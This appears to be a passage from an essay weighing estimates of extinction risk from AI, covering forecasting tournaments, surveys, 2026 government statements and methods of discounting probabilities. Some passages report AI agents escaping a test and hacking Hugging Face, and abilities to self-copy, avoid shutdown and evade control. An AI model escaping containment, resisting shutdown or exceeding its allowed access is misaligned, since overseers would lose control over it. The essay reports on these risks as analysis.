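People who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer questions about it. The 2022 edition of the researcher survey, which also produced a median of 5%, got responses from only 17% of the people it contacted. At least half of those respondents, or 8.5% of everyone contacted, answered 5% or more. Had everyone responded, that share could have been anywhere from 8.5%, if every non-respondent gave a lower number, to 91.5%, if none did. Neither extreme is likely, but we can't narrow the range using the response rate alone.

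The tournament's experts were a more unusual group. The organisers recruited them through organisations working on existential risk, university departments, AI companies, blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11%. About half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the final expert figures come from people willing to spend months on the subject.

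Selection effects are clearest among people who work on preventing catastrophe. In February 2026, 59 people at an invitation-only summit on existential risk estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Their median answer was 25%, and the lowest was 5%, the same as the AI researchers' median. The question covered every cause, not only AI. Some respondents thought disempowerment much more likely than extinction, and one put extinction itself below 10%.

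*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of a still more worried group, the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The survey used the 2023 researchers' question but added the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Most of those who had known little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. An hour of argument can evidently change newcomers' estimates a lot, which is a reason not to treat them as settled judgements.

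Selection could also have made some figures too low. Ezra Karger, the tournament's lead author, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to join. But three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who joined may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger also warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates, since both could be too high or too low.

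Ties to effective altruism don't fully explain the gap between the groups. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that the tournament's nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%. The philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of the movement, had put the chance of *any* existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over a century. Experts who had just adopted the movement's views should have given a lower number. The institute also found that people who gave high probabilities for AI tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats, so part of the difference may come from a general belief that the world is fragile.

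The premise about people is therefore a strong objection to the estimates from the summit and the Harvard audience, and a fairly strong one to those from the tournament's experts. It is weaker against the 2023 survey, because that survey selected people by their publications. It is weakest against the superforecasters. Few of them had ties to effective altruism, and their median probability of extinction from AI was still 0.38%, or about 1 in 260.

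### Wording, anchors and copied answers

The wording experiment that titotal cites was part of the tournament project. For extinction from any cause, changing the wording lowered the public's median estimate from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. In a separate American poll, where respondents answered in percentages, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 15%. The public's answers are too unstable to be of much use for setting a budget.

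The experts' and superforecasters' figures may be steadier than the public's. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but even a thousandth of the public's factor would change an estimate 750-fold. The version that asked for odds also gave examples of very rare events, so it isn't clear whether the format or the examples changed people's answers.

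Participants in the tournament also saw other people's earlier estimates. The background material on AI listed seven, and four were exactly 5%. The AI experts' final median was 3%, which may partly reflect what they had read. But seeing earlier estimates could also have kept some participants' own estimates low. One participant who gave 22% suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% as the highest respectable estimate and had not wanted to exceed it.

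Language models do much more of this copying. In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 of them, from 33 developers, the question put to researchers in 2023. Their median was 10%, and 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. The models' answers aren't independent, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include the published surveys, and their developers then trained them further in similar ways. In their short explanations, 18% referred to experts, surveys, forecasters or the like. The estimates rose with the models' price, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, and Kauk leaves open whether more capable systems understand something about themselves that others don't. For now, the simplest explanation is that the models repeat what people have written.

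The word "catastrophic" also causes confusion. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, while the expert panel gave 1% at most by 2030. These figures need not conflict, because in the MIT study a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. The financial threshold is not very high. In the panel's rapid scenario, experts gave a one-in-four chance that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI alone would reach $93 billion or more in 2031.

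### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results. Four of those 38 were about progress in AI. Three were about scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and the fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

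Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 for the four questions. The questions are far from independent, because a model that improves at mathematics usually improves at other tests too. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts, but the strength of the evidence is probably closer to that of one question.

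The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology because they expected less technical change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while their median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters also expected less technical change than the experts in AI, which made their forecasts there less accurate.

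Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Neither group was more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

The institute also compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk, and found no significant correlation. So neither sceptics nor people who fear extinction can dismiss the other side's estimates as the work of bad forecasters. But the comparison had little chance of finding a difference, because participants who disagreed strongly about long-run risk had made much the same short-run forecasts, as Karger had already told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024.

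### Indirect evidence about the long-range forecasts

The tournament's organisers see some signs that the most worried participants were less careful when forecasting the distant future. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. The organisers think this fits a pattern in which people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when they no longer risk being embarrassed by the outcome.

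The ordinary forecasts for 2024 and the alarming ones for 2100 may be consistent, since someone who expects AI to remain manageable until it greatly surpasses humans should make both. The overestimates of other people's views are harder to excuse, and may come from spending a lot of time among people who agree.

Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts also gave lower probabilities of extinction. Among superforecasters, the best fifth had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. This is weak evidence for the low figures, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. In a tournament where most participants gave low probabilities, someone with a low estimate could score well just by making that assumption.

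Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with an excellent record, has given a much higher figure than the superforecasters. Thirteen of its forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. A takeover might not kill everyone, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the tournament's, but forecasters with strong records don't always give low estimates.

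The superforecasters' 2022 figures are also probably out of date. Over nine months, superforecasters on the panel raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Both groups now give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly an AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Assuming that happens, the median date is 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

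The tournament also asked for the probability of extinction if such a system, or one with a similarly transformative effect, arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median then rose more than fourfold, to about 1%. If they applied their 2022 reasoning to their present timelines, they would put the probability of extinction by 2100 nearer 1% than 0.38%. This assumes that their other views have not changed, and the definitions of AGI are not identical.

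The superforecasters and experts may still be underestimating how fast AI will progress. In the spring of 2026, both groups forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours and the experts' was 3.4. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

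### Why sceptics and worried experts disagree

Months of argument in the tournament changed few minds. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group of 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. The worried experts came through referrals from the effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. The study could therefore be used to examine the disagreement, but not to estimate how common each view is.

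Participants estimated the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, which the institute defined as extinction or a collapse so severe that, for at least a million years, either the population stays below 1 million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics began with a median of 0.10% and the worried experts with 25%. After eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants attributed their changes to something other than the arguments.

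Misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement, since both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried expert. The two sides also had broadly similar expectations about what would happen by 2030. Participants looked for questions that would be resolved by then and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together, but one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

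That question was whether METR or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. The OpenAI agents that escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face in 2026 showed some related abilities, but not everything the question required. The sceptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated, so such incidents could change their estimates more than further debate would.

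The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried experts an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. But the worried experts' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also thought that killing every human would be difficult even for an advanced AI, and they expected dangerous goals to be less common and society to respond better to warnings than the worried experts did.

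The gap narrows over longer periods and for a wider range of outcomes. Asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low human well-being, and the worried experts gave 40%. Many sceptics described even their low estimates for this century as worrying, so the 0.12% figure does not mean they thought AI was safe. But a danger that is mostly centuries away is a weaker reason to spend money this year, so their view of the timing does help the case for a small budget now.

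These differences reflect two starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried experts started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They also relied more on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of predicting the future. A commenter on the study suggested that this might come from the predictions themselves rather than from temperament, since anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it would happen, while someone predicting continuity can point to the past.

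### Where forecasters would put the money

Participants in the tournament also divided resources among the main threats to humanity, once at the start and once at the end. They allocated an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. The experts gave AI the largest share every time. So did the superforecasters, except that at the end they gave nuclear weapons the largest share of the $50 billion and AI the second largest.

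The superforecasters wanted more work on AI even though their probabilities were low. They put the chance of nuclear weapons killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 4%, nearly twice their figure for AI, but they thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction by then. They may also have thought that AI was relatively neglected, so that an extra $10,000 would achieve more there.

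The exercise provides only limited support for a larger government budget. Participants had to spend all the money on catastrophic risks, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would have taken any of it from hospitals or schools. The answers also date from 2022, and opinions about where to spend additional money may have changed. At the February 2026 summit, where the median risk estimate was 25%, respondents leaned slightly towards putting fewer of their community's resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. They wanted more put into preventing people from using AI to seize power.

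## What officials and legislators say about the risk

Sceptics also claim that high estimates don't represent official opinion. The simplest test would be to compare an official figure with the AI researchers' 5% or the superforecasters' 0.38%. Governments and international bodies wrote a great deal about AI risk in 2026, but they gave very few numerical estimates.

### Official assessments

At the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, governments asked for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition of this account, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The published list includes Britain, China and the EU, but not the United States. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily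 represent the views of any government that supported it, so it is poor evidence of what governments believe, though good evidence of what scientists have told them.

Experts' views vary widely on the likelihood of loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's control, according to the report as summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. In the 2025 edition, as quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because it would be so severe. Kapoor helped write the 2026 edition and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so that edition isn't the work of worried experts alone.

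The United Nations has a separate panel of 40 independent experts, which Bengio co-chairs. In July the panel published a *Preliminary Report* warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, and that clear evidence of a danger may come too late to act on. Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters, took this to mean that there is no guarantee against catastrophic harm, which is compatible with a probability of one in two or one in a million.

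In a September brief, the panel examined the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Its summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, states that the panel does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), adds that the panel does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

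Britain does publish probabilities for many other disasters. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, covers the likelihood and impact of the most serious risks facing the country. For example, the government puts the likelihood of a widespread digital outage at anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

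AI does not fit easily into the UK's National Risk Register. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a "chronic risk", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Chronic risks are long-running problems rather than sudden emergencies, so there is no single event whose likelihood officials could score. The 2026 edition added seven risks, including interference in elections and other democratic processes and several cyber threats. The government's announcement, as reported by Defence Online (2026), mentioned that AI makes cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) highlights six risks: a new pandemic, hostile states, water shortages,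 power cuts, terrorism and flooding.

AI's absence from those six means little, because the register is for people who prepare for emergencies, such as businesses and voluntary groups. They can stock up for a power cut but can do almost nothing about human extinction.

The American equivalent is the *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released in March. AI is a major theme, but Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) emphasises its use in combat and its economic importance. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, similarly describes an assessment in which AI, quantum computing and advanced chips are the main components of national power, and China is the chief competitor. Intelligence agencies concentrate on what foreign rivals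 might do with AI rather than on whether anyone can control it, so the assessment is a poor guide to what American officials think about extinction.

The nearest thing to a government judgement on loss of control is a letter that the director of Britain's AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November. Burnham read parts of it to MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that they also told Burnham that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

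In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found that some of the abilities an AI would need to evade human control were improving, and that every system it had tested had weaknesses in its safeguards. But the passages that Burnham read out give no probability, and they refer to "harm", which could fall far short of extinction.

### Why a missing probability is not a low one

An agency might publish no probability because it thinks the risk is tiny, has no method it trusts, considers the subject another agency's job, or fears the headlines. Its silence is evidence of a low private estimate only to the extent that officials with low estimates are more likely to stay silent than officials with high ones.

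Suppose we think a scientific panel is equally likely to privately consider the risk high or low. The panel rarely publishes figures, and would publish none 90% of the time if it thought the risk was high and 95% of the time if it thought the risk was low. Learning that it has published none then raises the chance that it privately considers the risk low from 50% to just 51%.

A body's silence is stronger evidence that it privately thinks a risk is low if it usually publishes figures for the dangers it takes seriously. If it would publish a figure 80% of the time for a high risk and 10% of the time for a low one, its silence raises the chance of a low private estimate from 50% to 82%. This reasoning would apply to the National Risk Register if an AI catastrophe clearly fell within its scope, but the "chronic" label makes that doubtful. The UN panel's silence is much weaker evidence, since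 the panel explained that it was not estimating a probability.

When a report gives no probability, people tend to judge the likelihood themselves. In the Associated Press report *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, Borenstein (2026) described the UN brief as warning of a "slight but real" potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. The panel estimated no probability, so "slight" seems to be the reporter's reading.

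In red-teaming, testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues point out that finding no risks this way does not show that the risks are low, because testers often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

Leaving the probability of extinction out of a cost-benefit calculation has the same effect as setting it to zero. Neither the UN panel nor the AI Security Institute supports a value of zero, though none of this shows that the probability is high. Some officials have treated their own uncertainty as a reason to take the risks seriously. In a 2025 letter to Parliament, Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, wrote that the government did not yet know the full extent of the risks from AI models themselves, but could not ignore them.

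### What office-holders said in 2026

President Trump has been the most prominent sceptic. On 14 September he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). At the United Nations on 22 September, he compared people who say AI will kill everyone to those who warned about climate change, and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

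His tone had softened by November. Early that month, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". These statements show a limited change in his policy position, but not whether he had also changed his mind about extinction.

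British ministers became more alarmed. In July the Foreign Secretary, Yvette Cooper, compared the risks from AI to those from nuclear weapons and called for international rules to prevent an "AI Hiroshima", according to the OECD's machine-written summary, *UK Foreign Secretary Warns of Catastrophic AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). Hours after Trump's speech at the UN, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported.

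On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes his fear of a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction, in ways that people might be unable to control. He wants the G20 countries to agree on four principles: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good. He also told the MPs that he did not want to alarm anybody.

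Debate in Washington over CAISI, the government's testing body, was mostly about resources. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science and technology official, told a House committee on 22 July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". His reason was that the government struggles to recruit specialists who could earn far more in private companies. Representative Obernolte, a Republican, argued that the "loss of control at OpenAI" and the hacking of Hugging Face showed how urgent CAISI's work was. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had earlier said she would have supported Obernolte's amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million.

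Some members of both parties supported expanding CAISI, the AI testing body, as did some officials in the administration, although the president calls AI extinction a hoax. Someone can dismiss the extinction risk and still support this expansion, because CAISI also works on more immediate dangers. The calls for more money are therefore weak evidence that legislators accept high estimates of extinction risk.

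### Public statements and private beliefs

Politicians speak to win support, reassure voters and gain leverage in negotiations, as well as to say what they believe. Trump has a reason to play down the danger because he wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Burnham is about to chair the G20 and wants an agreement on AI there, which may be easier to get if he plays the danger up. He also spoke days after a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, which he said AI had apparently assisted. Either man may have been entirely sincere, but we can't tell from the speeches.

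These officials' statements are also compatible with a wide range of probabilities. Trump rejected the claim that AI *is going to* destroy the world, but someone who put the probability at 2% would reject that claim too. "Hoax" suggests a much lower probability without specifying one. Burnham's principle that humans must always retain control is no more precise, since people also take precautions against very unlikely events.

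Formal answers to legislators are often just as hard to interpret. An MP asked what assessment the British government had made of current methods for modelling risks from the most advanced AI. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied on 5 March that the AI Security Institute existed to deepen understanding of those risks, according to Parallel Parliament. His reply leaves his view of the methods unclear.

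The officials who speak publicly about AI are also a self-selected group. Britain has 650 MPs and the US Congress has 535 voting members, and most of them have no particular reason to discuss extinction. A few who are unusually worried or dismissive can easily dominate the news.

An anonymous survey would be better evidence, but no published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of legislators, their staff or civil servants how likely AI is to cause extinction. The sample could be small. If 100 randomly chosen MPs all answered, the share giving a probability above 1% would be accurate to within about nine percentage points, with 95% confidence. Getting politicians to answer would be harder, and the wording would matter a great deal, because the public's answers changed a lot when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. The survey should also ask about extinction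 and loss of control separately, because officials talk far more about loss of control.

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This figure measures how many people are concerned, not how likely they think extinction is, and legislators may not share their concern.

### How much official opinion can support

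The official bodies and office-holders described here have endorsed neither a figure like Hubinger's 10% nor one like 0.01%. This evidence doesn't establish that high estimates are unrepresentative of official opinion, because nobody has measured that opinion. Public statements are split, with the British government treating loss of control as a serious possibility and the American president ridiculing the idea of an AI takeover. Some of the president's own officials and allies want more testing.

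A survey showing that most officials put the probability of extinction at 0.01% would only slightly strengthen the sceptical defence. It would be strong evidence against the higher estimates if officials had good information that researchers lacked. Some may have seen classified tests, but Burnham said that his own warning came from the AI Security Institute, conversations with AI companies and other leaders. Treating his view as independent evidence would count some of the same experts twice, as would treating the view of a minister who had heard only from sceptics that way. Elected officials' authority over government spending doesn't make their estimates more accurate.

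## How far an unreliable estimate should be discounted

An official who distrusts the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% still needs a number for a cost-benefit calculation. How far to correct an unreliable estimate depends on what else one knows. For example, a reading of 40°C from a faulty thermometer is almost certainly too high in London in January but may be about right in Delhi in June.

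Different ways of correcting the same 5% estimate give answers that differ by a factor of thousands. The researchers' question had no deadline and covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so 5% is only a round starting figure here for extinction by 2100.

### Mixing

The simplest method asks how likely the estimate is to be sound, and what one would believe if it were not:

discounted probability = chance that the estimate is sound × estimate + chance that it is unsound × probability in that case

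Someone who gives the 5% estimate only a 1% chance of being sound, and assumes there is no risk otherwise, arrives at 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. This is already a harsh discount. To reach one in a million the same way, a sceptic would have to give the researchers' estimate a 1 in 50,000 chance of being sound, and complaints about low response rates and anchoring don't justify being that sure it is unsound.

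Assuming zero risk if the estimate is unsound also favours the sceptic. An unsound estimate can be too low, or it can be too high while the true risk is still above zero. If the assumed risk in these cases is 0.1% instead of zero, the result rises to about 0.15%, most of which comes from that assumption.

### Shrinking towards a prior

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, criticized people who multiplied estimates that looked too optimistic by 1%, 10% or 20% with no apparent reason for the choice. He argued that the right discount depends on how rough the estimate is, how much one knew beforehand, and how far the estimate is from what one expected. He was arguing partly against the claim that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best ones to support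 because almost any chance of success would justify them.

His example of a better method comes from BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. It added ten imaginary reviews at the average rating, 3.66 out of 5, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scored 3.97, and one with a hundred scored 4.88. The average serves as a prior, the belief one holds before seeing the evidence, and a few good reviews raise the score only slightly above it.

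For a prior and an estimate with bell-shaped uncertainty, the formula is:

adjusted value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior

w = variance of the prior ÷ (variance of the prior + variance of the estimate's error)

Probabilities that differ by factors of thousands are easier to handle on a logarithmic scale, where the method averages the exponents. One in a million is 10⁻⁶ and 5% is about 10⁻¹·³. With equal weights, the average is 10⁻³·⁶⁵, or about 0.02%, which discounts the 5% figure by a factor of more than 200.

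The result depends heavily on the prior, which is difficult to choose. If the prior and the 5% estimate get equal weights, a prior of 1 in 10,000 gives 0.2%, and a prior of one in a billion gives 0.0007%. Karnofsky conceded that a prior needs a reference class, and that a formal adjustment is usually impossible because reference classes are debatable. He preferred to rely on openly stated intuition. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject every proposed reference class for extinction from AI. A sceptic who agrees with them but shrinks the 5% estimate towards one in a million is using a prior that has no better support than the estimate.

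### Allowing for selection

People may also have singled out AI because it looked worst among many possible threats. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains why the top item in a ranking tends to fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. If 100 options are all worth nothing and each estimate has a random error that averages zero, the best-looking option will typically seem to be worth about 2.5 standard deviations of the error, because it is the most overestimated.

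titotal applied this idea to extinction in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026). In the main simulation a researcher estimates the probability of 100 threats, and about two-thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. In the median run, the researcher overestimates the top-ranked threat about 60,000-fold. With smaller errors and a wider range of true risks, the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold.

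Several readers replied that the assumptions produce the result. The true probabilities in the main simulation start at 1 in 10 million, and only one threat in 100,000 has a true probability above 1%, so an estimate of 5% is almost certain to be far too high even before anyone ranks the threats. One reader also objected that several people had independently identified AI as a danger long before anyone ranked threats numerically. titotal thinks the early enthusiasts influenced everyone else. Both are partly right, but a common origin for the worry wouldn't show how large the error in the estimate is.

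Another problem with using the 60,000 as a discount is that it is a median. Under titotal's main assumptions, a threat that appears to have a 5% probability has a median true probability of about 1 in 2.5 million, but a mean of about 1 in 43,000, because a small share of such threats really are dangerous. An expected-value calculation uses the mean, so the appropriate discount is about 2,000-fold, which is still very large. But anyone who shrinks estimates towards titotal's prior has already made this correction and shouldn't make another one for the ranking.

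### Why a wide spread raises the mean

The gap between median and mean matters whenever someone is unsure of a probability by a factor of ten or more. As titotal notes, multiplying several uncertain figures tends to produce a lognormal distribution, which looks like a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Its mean is:

mean = median × exp[(2.303 × s)² ÷ 2]

where s is the standard deviation in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If the median is 0.01% and s is 1, the mean is about 0.14%, or 14 times the median. Roughly three-fifths of it comes from the 2.3% chance that the risk is above 1%.

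If s is 2, the formula gives a mean of about 400%, which is impossible for a probability. Counting every value above 100% as 100% lowers the mean to about 4%. With s this large, the mean depends almost entirely on the far upper end of the curve, where nobody has any data.

This also changes the earlier shrinkage result, since 0.02% was the median of the distribution produced by combining the prior with the estimate. The table shows both figures for a prior with a median of one in a million and an estimate of 5%.

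| Uncertainty of the prior (orders of magnitude) | Error of the estimate (orders of magnitude) | Weight on the estimate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 0.0009% | 0.007% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 0.02% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 80% | 0.6% | 3.8% |

The two middle rows give the estimate the same weight and have the same median, but the person who is less sure of everything ends up with a mean about 20 times higher. Someone with a median of one in a million and an uncertainty of two orders of magnitude has a mean of about 0.35% before hearing from any researcher. A sceptic has to be fairly confident that the risk is low to end up with a very low mean probability.

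However, doubt raises the mean estimate only if the risk might be higher than expected. Someone who is sure the risk is below 0.1%, but has no idea how far below, can't have a mean estimate above 0.1%.

### Averaging people who disagree

A similar question arises when two forecasts differ. *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses the example of one expert who says 1% and another who says 10%. The ordinary (arithmetic) average is 5.5%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of the two odds multiplied together. Converted back to a probability, that is 3.2%.

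The choice of average matters far more for extinction from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the sceptics' median estimate was 0.12% and the worried experts' was 20%. The arithmetic average of the two is 10%, and the geometric average is 1.7%.

Geometric averaging has a good record on ordinary questions. It scored slightly better than arithmetic averaging across nearly 850 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. Another advantage is that, if all the forecasters agree on how strongly new evidence bears on the question, updating their forecasts and then averaging them gives the same result as averaging first and then updating. Arithmetic averaging has this property only if the forecasters who better anticipated the evidence get more weight afterwards. Some would call this reweighting an advantage, since the evidence shows who is more reliable.

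The geometric average can be too sensitive to extreme forecasts. If the sceptics had said one in a billion instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic average would have stayed at 10%, but the geometric average would have fallen to 0.0016%. A single forecast of zero makes the geometric average zero regardless of the other forecasts, and seven participants in the 2022 tournament gave that forecast for extinction from AI. The arithmetic average has the opposite fault, because it barely changes when a forecast drops from 0.1% to one in a billion, even if the low forecaster knows something important.

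The case for the arithmetic average is stronger when setting a budget. If an official thinks either group might be right and can't tell which, the expected number of deaths is the average of the deaths implied by each group's probability. If one group seems more credible, its estimate should get more weight. A sceptic who gives the worried experts a 5% chance of being right and the sceptics a 95% chance gets an average probability of 1.1%. This is the same mixing method as before, with the sceptics' estimate in place of the zero.

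The geometric mean makes more sense when each forecaster has a separate piece of the evidence. The 2023 study doesn't fit that description very well, since the two sides had spent eight weeks reading each other's arguments.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* shows how much an estimate can depend on these choices. The paper asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probabilities of six steps to a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AI. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%, and asking for the overall probability directly gave 23.2%. The paper then built thousands of artificial forecasts by picking an answer at random for each step, often from six different people. More than half of these forecasts were below 3%. Their geometric mean was 1.6%, but their arithmetic mean was nearly 10%.

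Picking answers from different people also assumes that the steps are unrelated. If an optimist gives each of six steps a 10% chance and a pessimist gives each 99%, their overall probabilities average 47%. Shuffling their answers step by step lowers the average to 2.6%, because a mixed forecast nearly always contains a few of the optimist's low answers. If the two disagree because of one underlying belief, such as how controllable AI is, the shuffled forecasts match nobody's view. Even so, the author expected most measures that were cost-effective at the higher figure to remain so at 1.6%.

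### Errors in the reasoning behind a low estimate

An estimate's unreliability can also be a reason to raise it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

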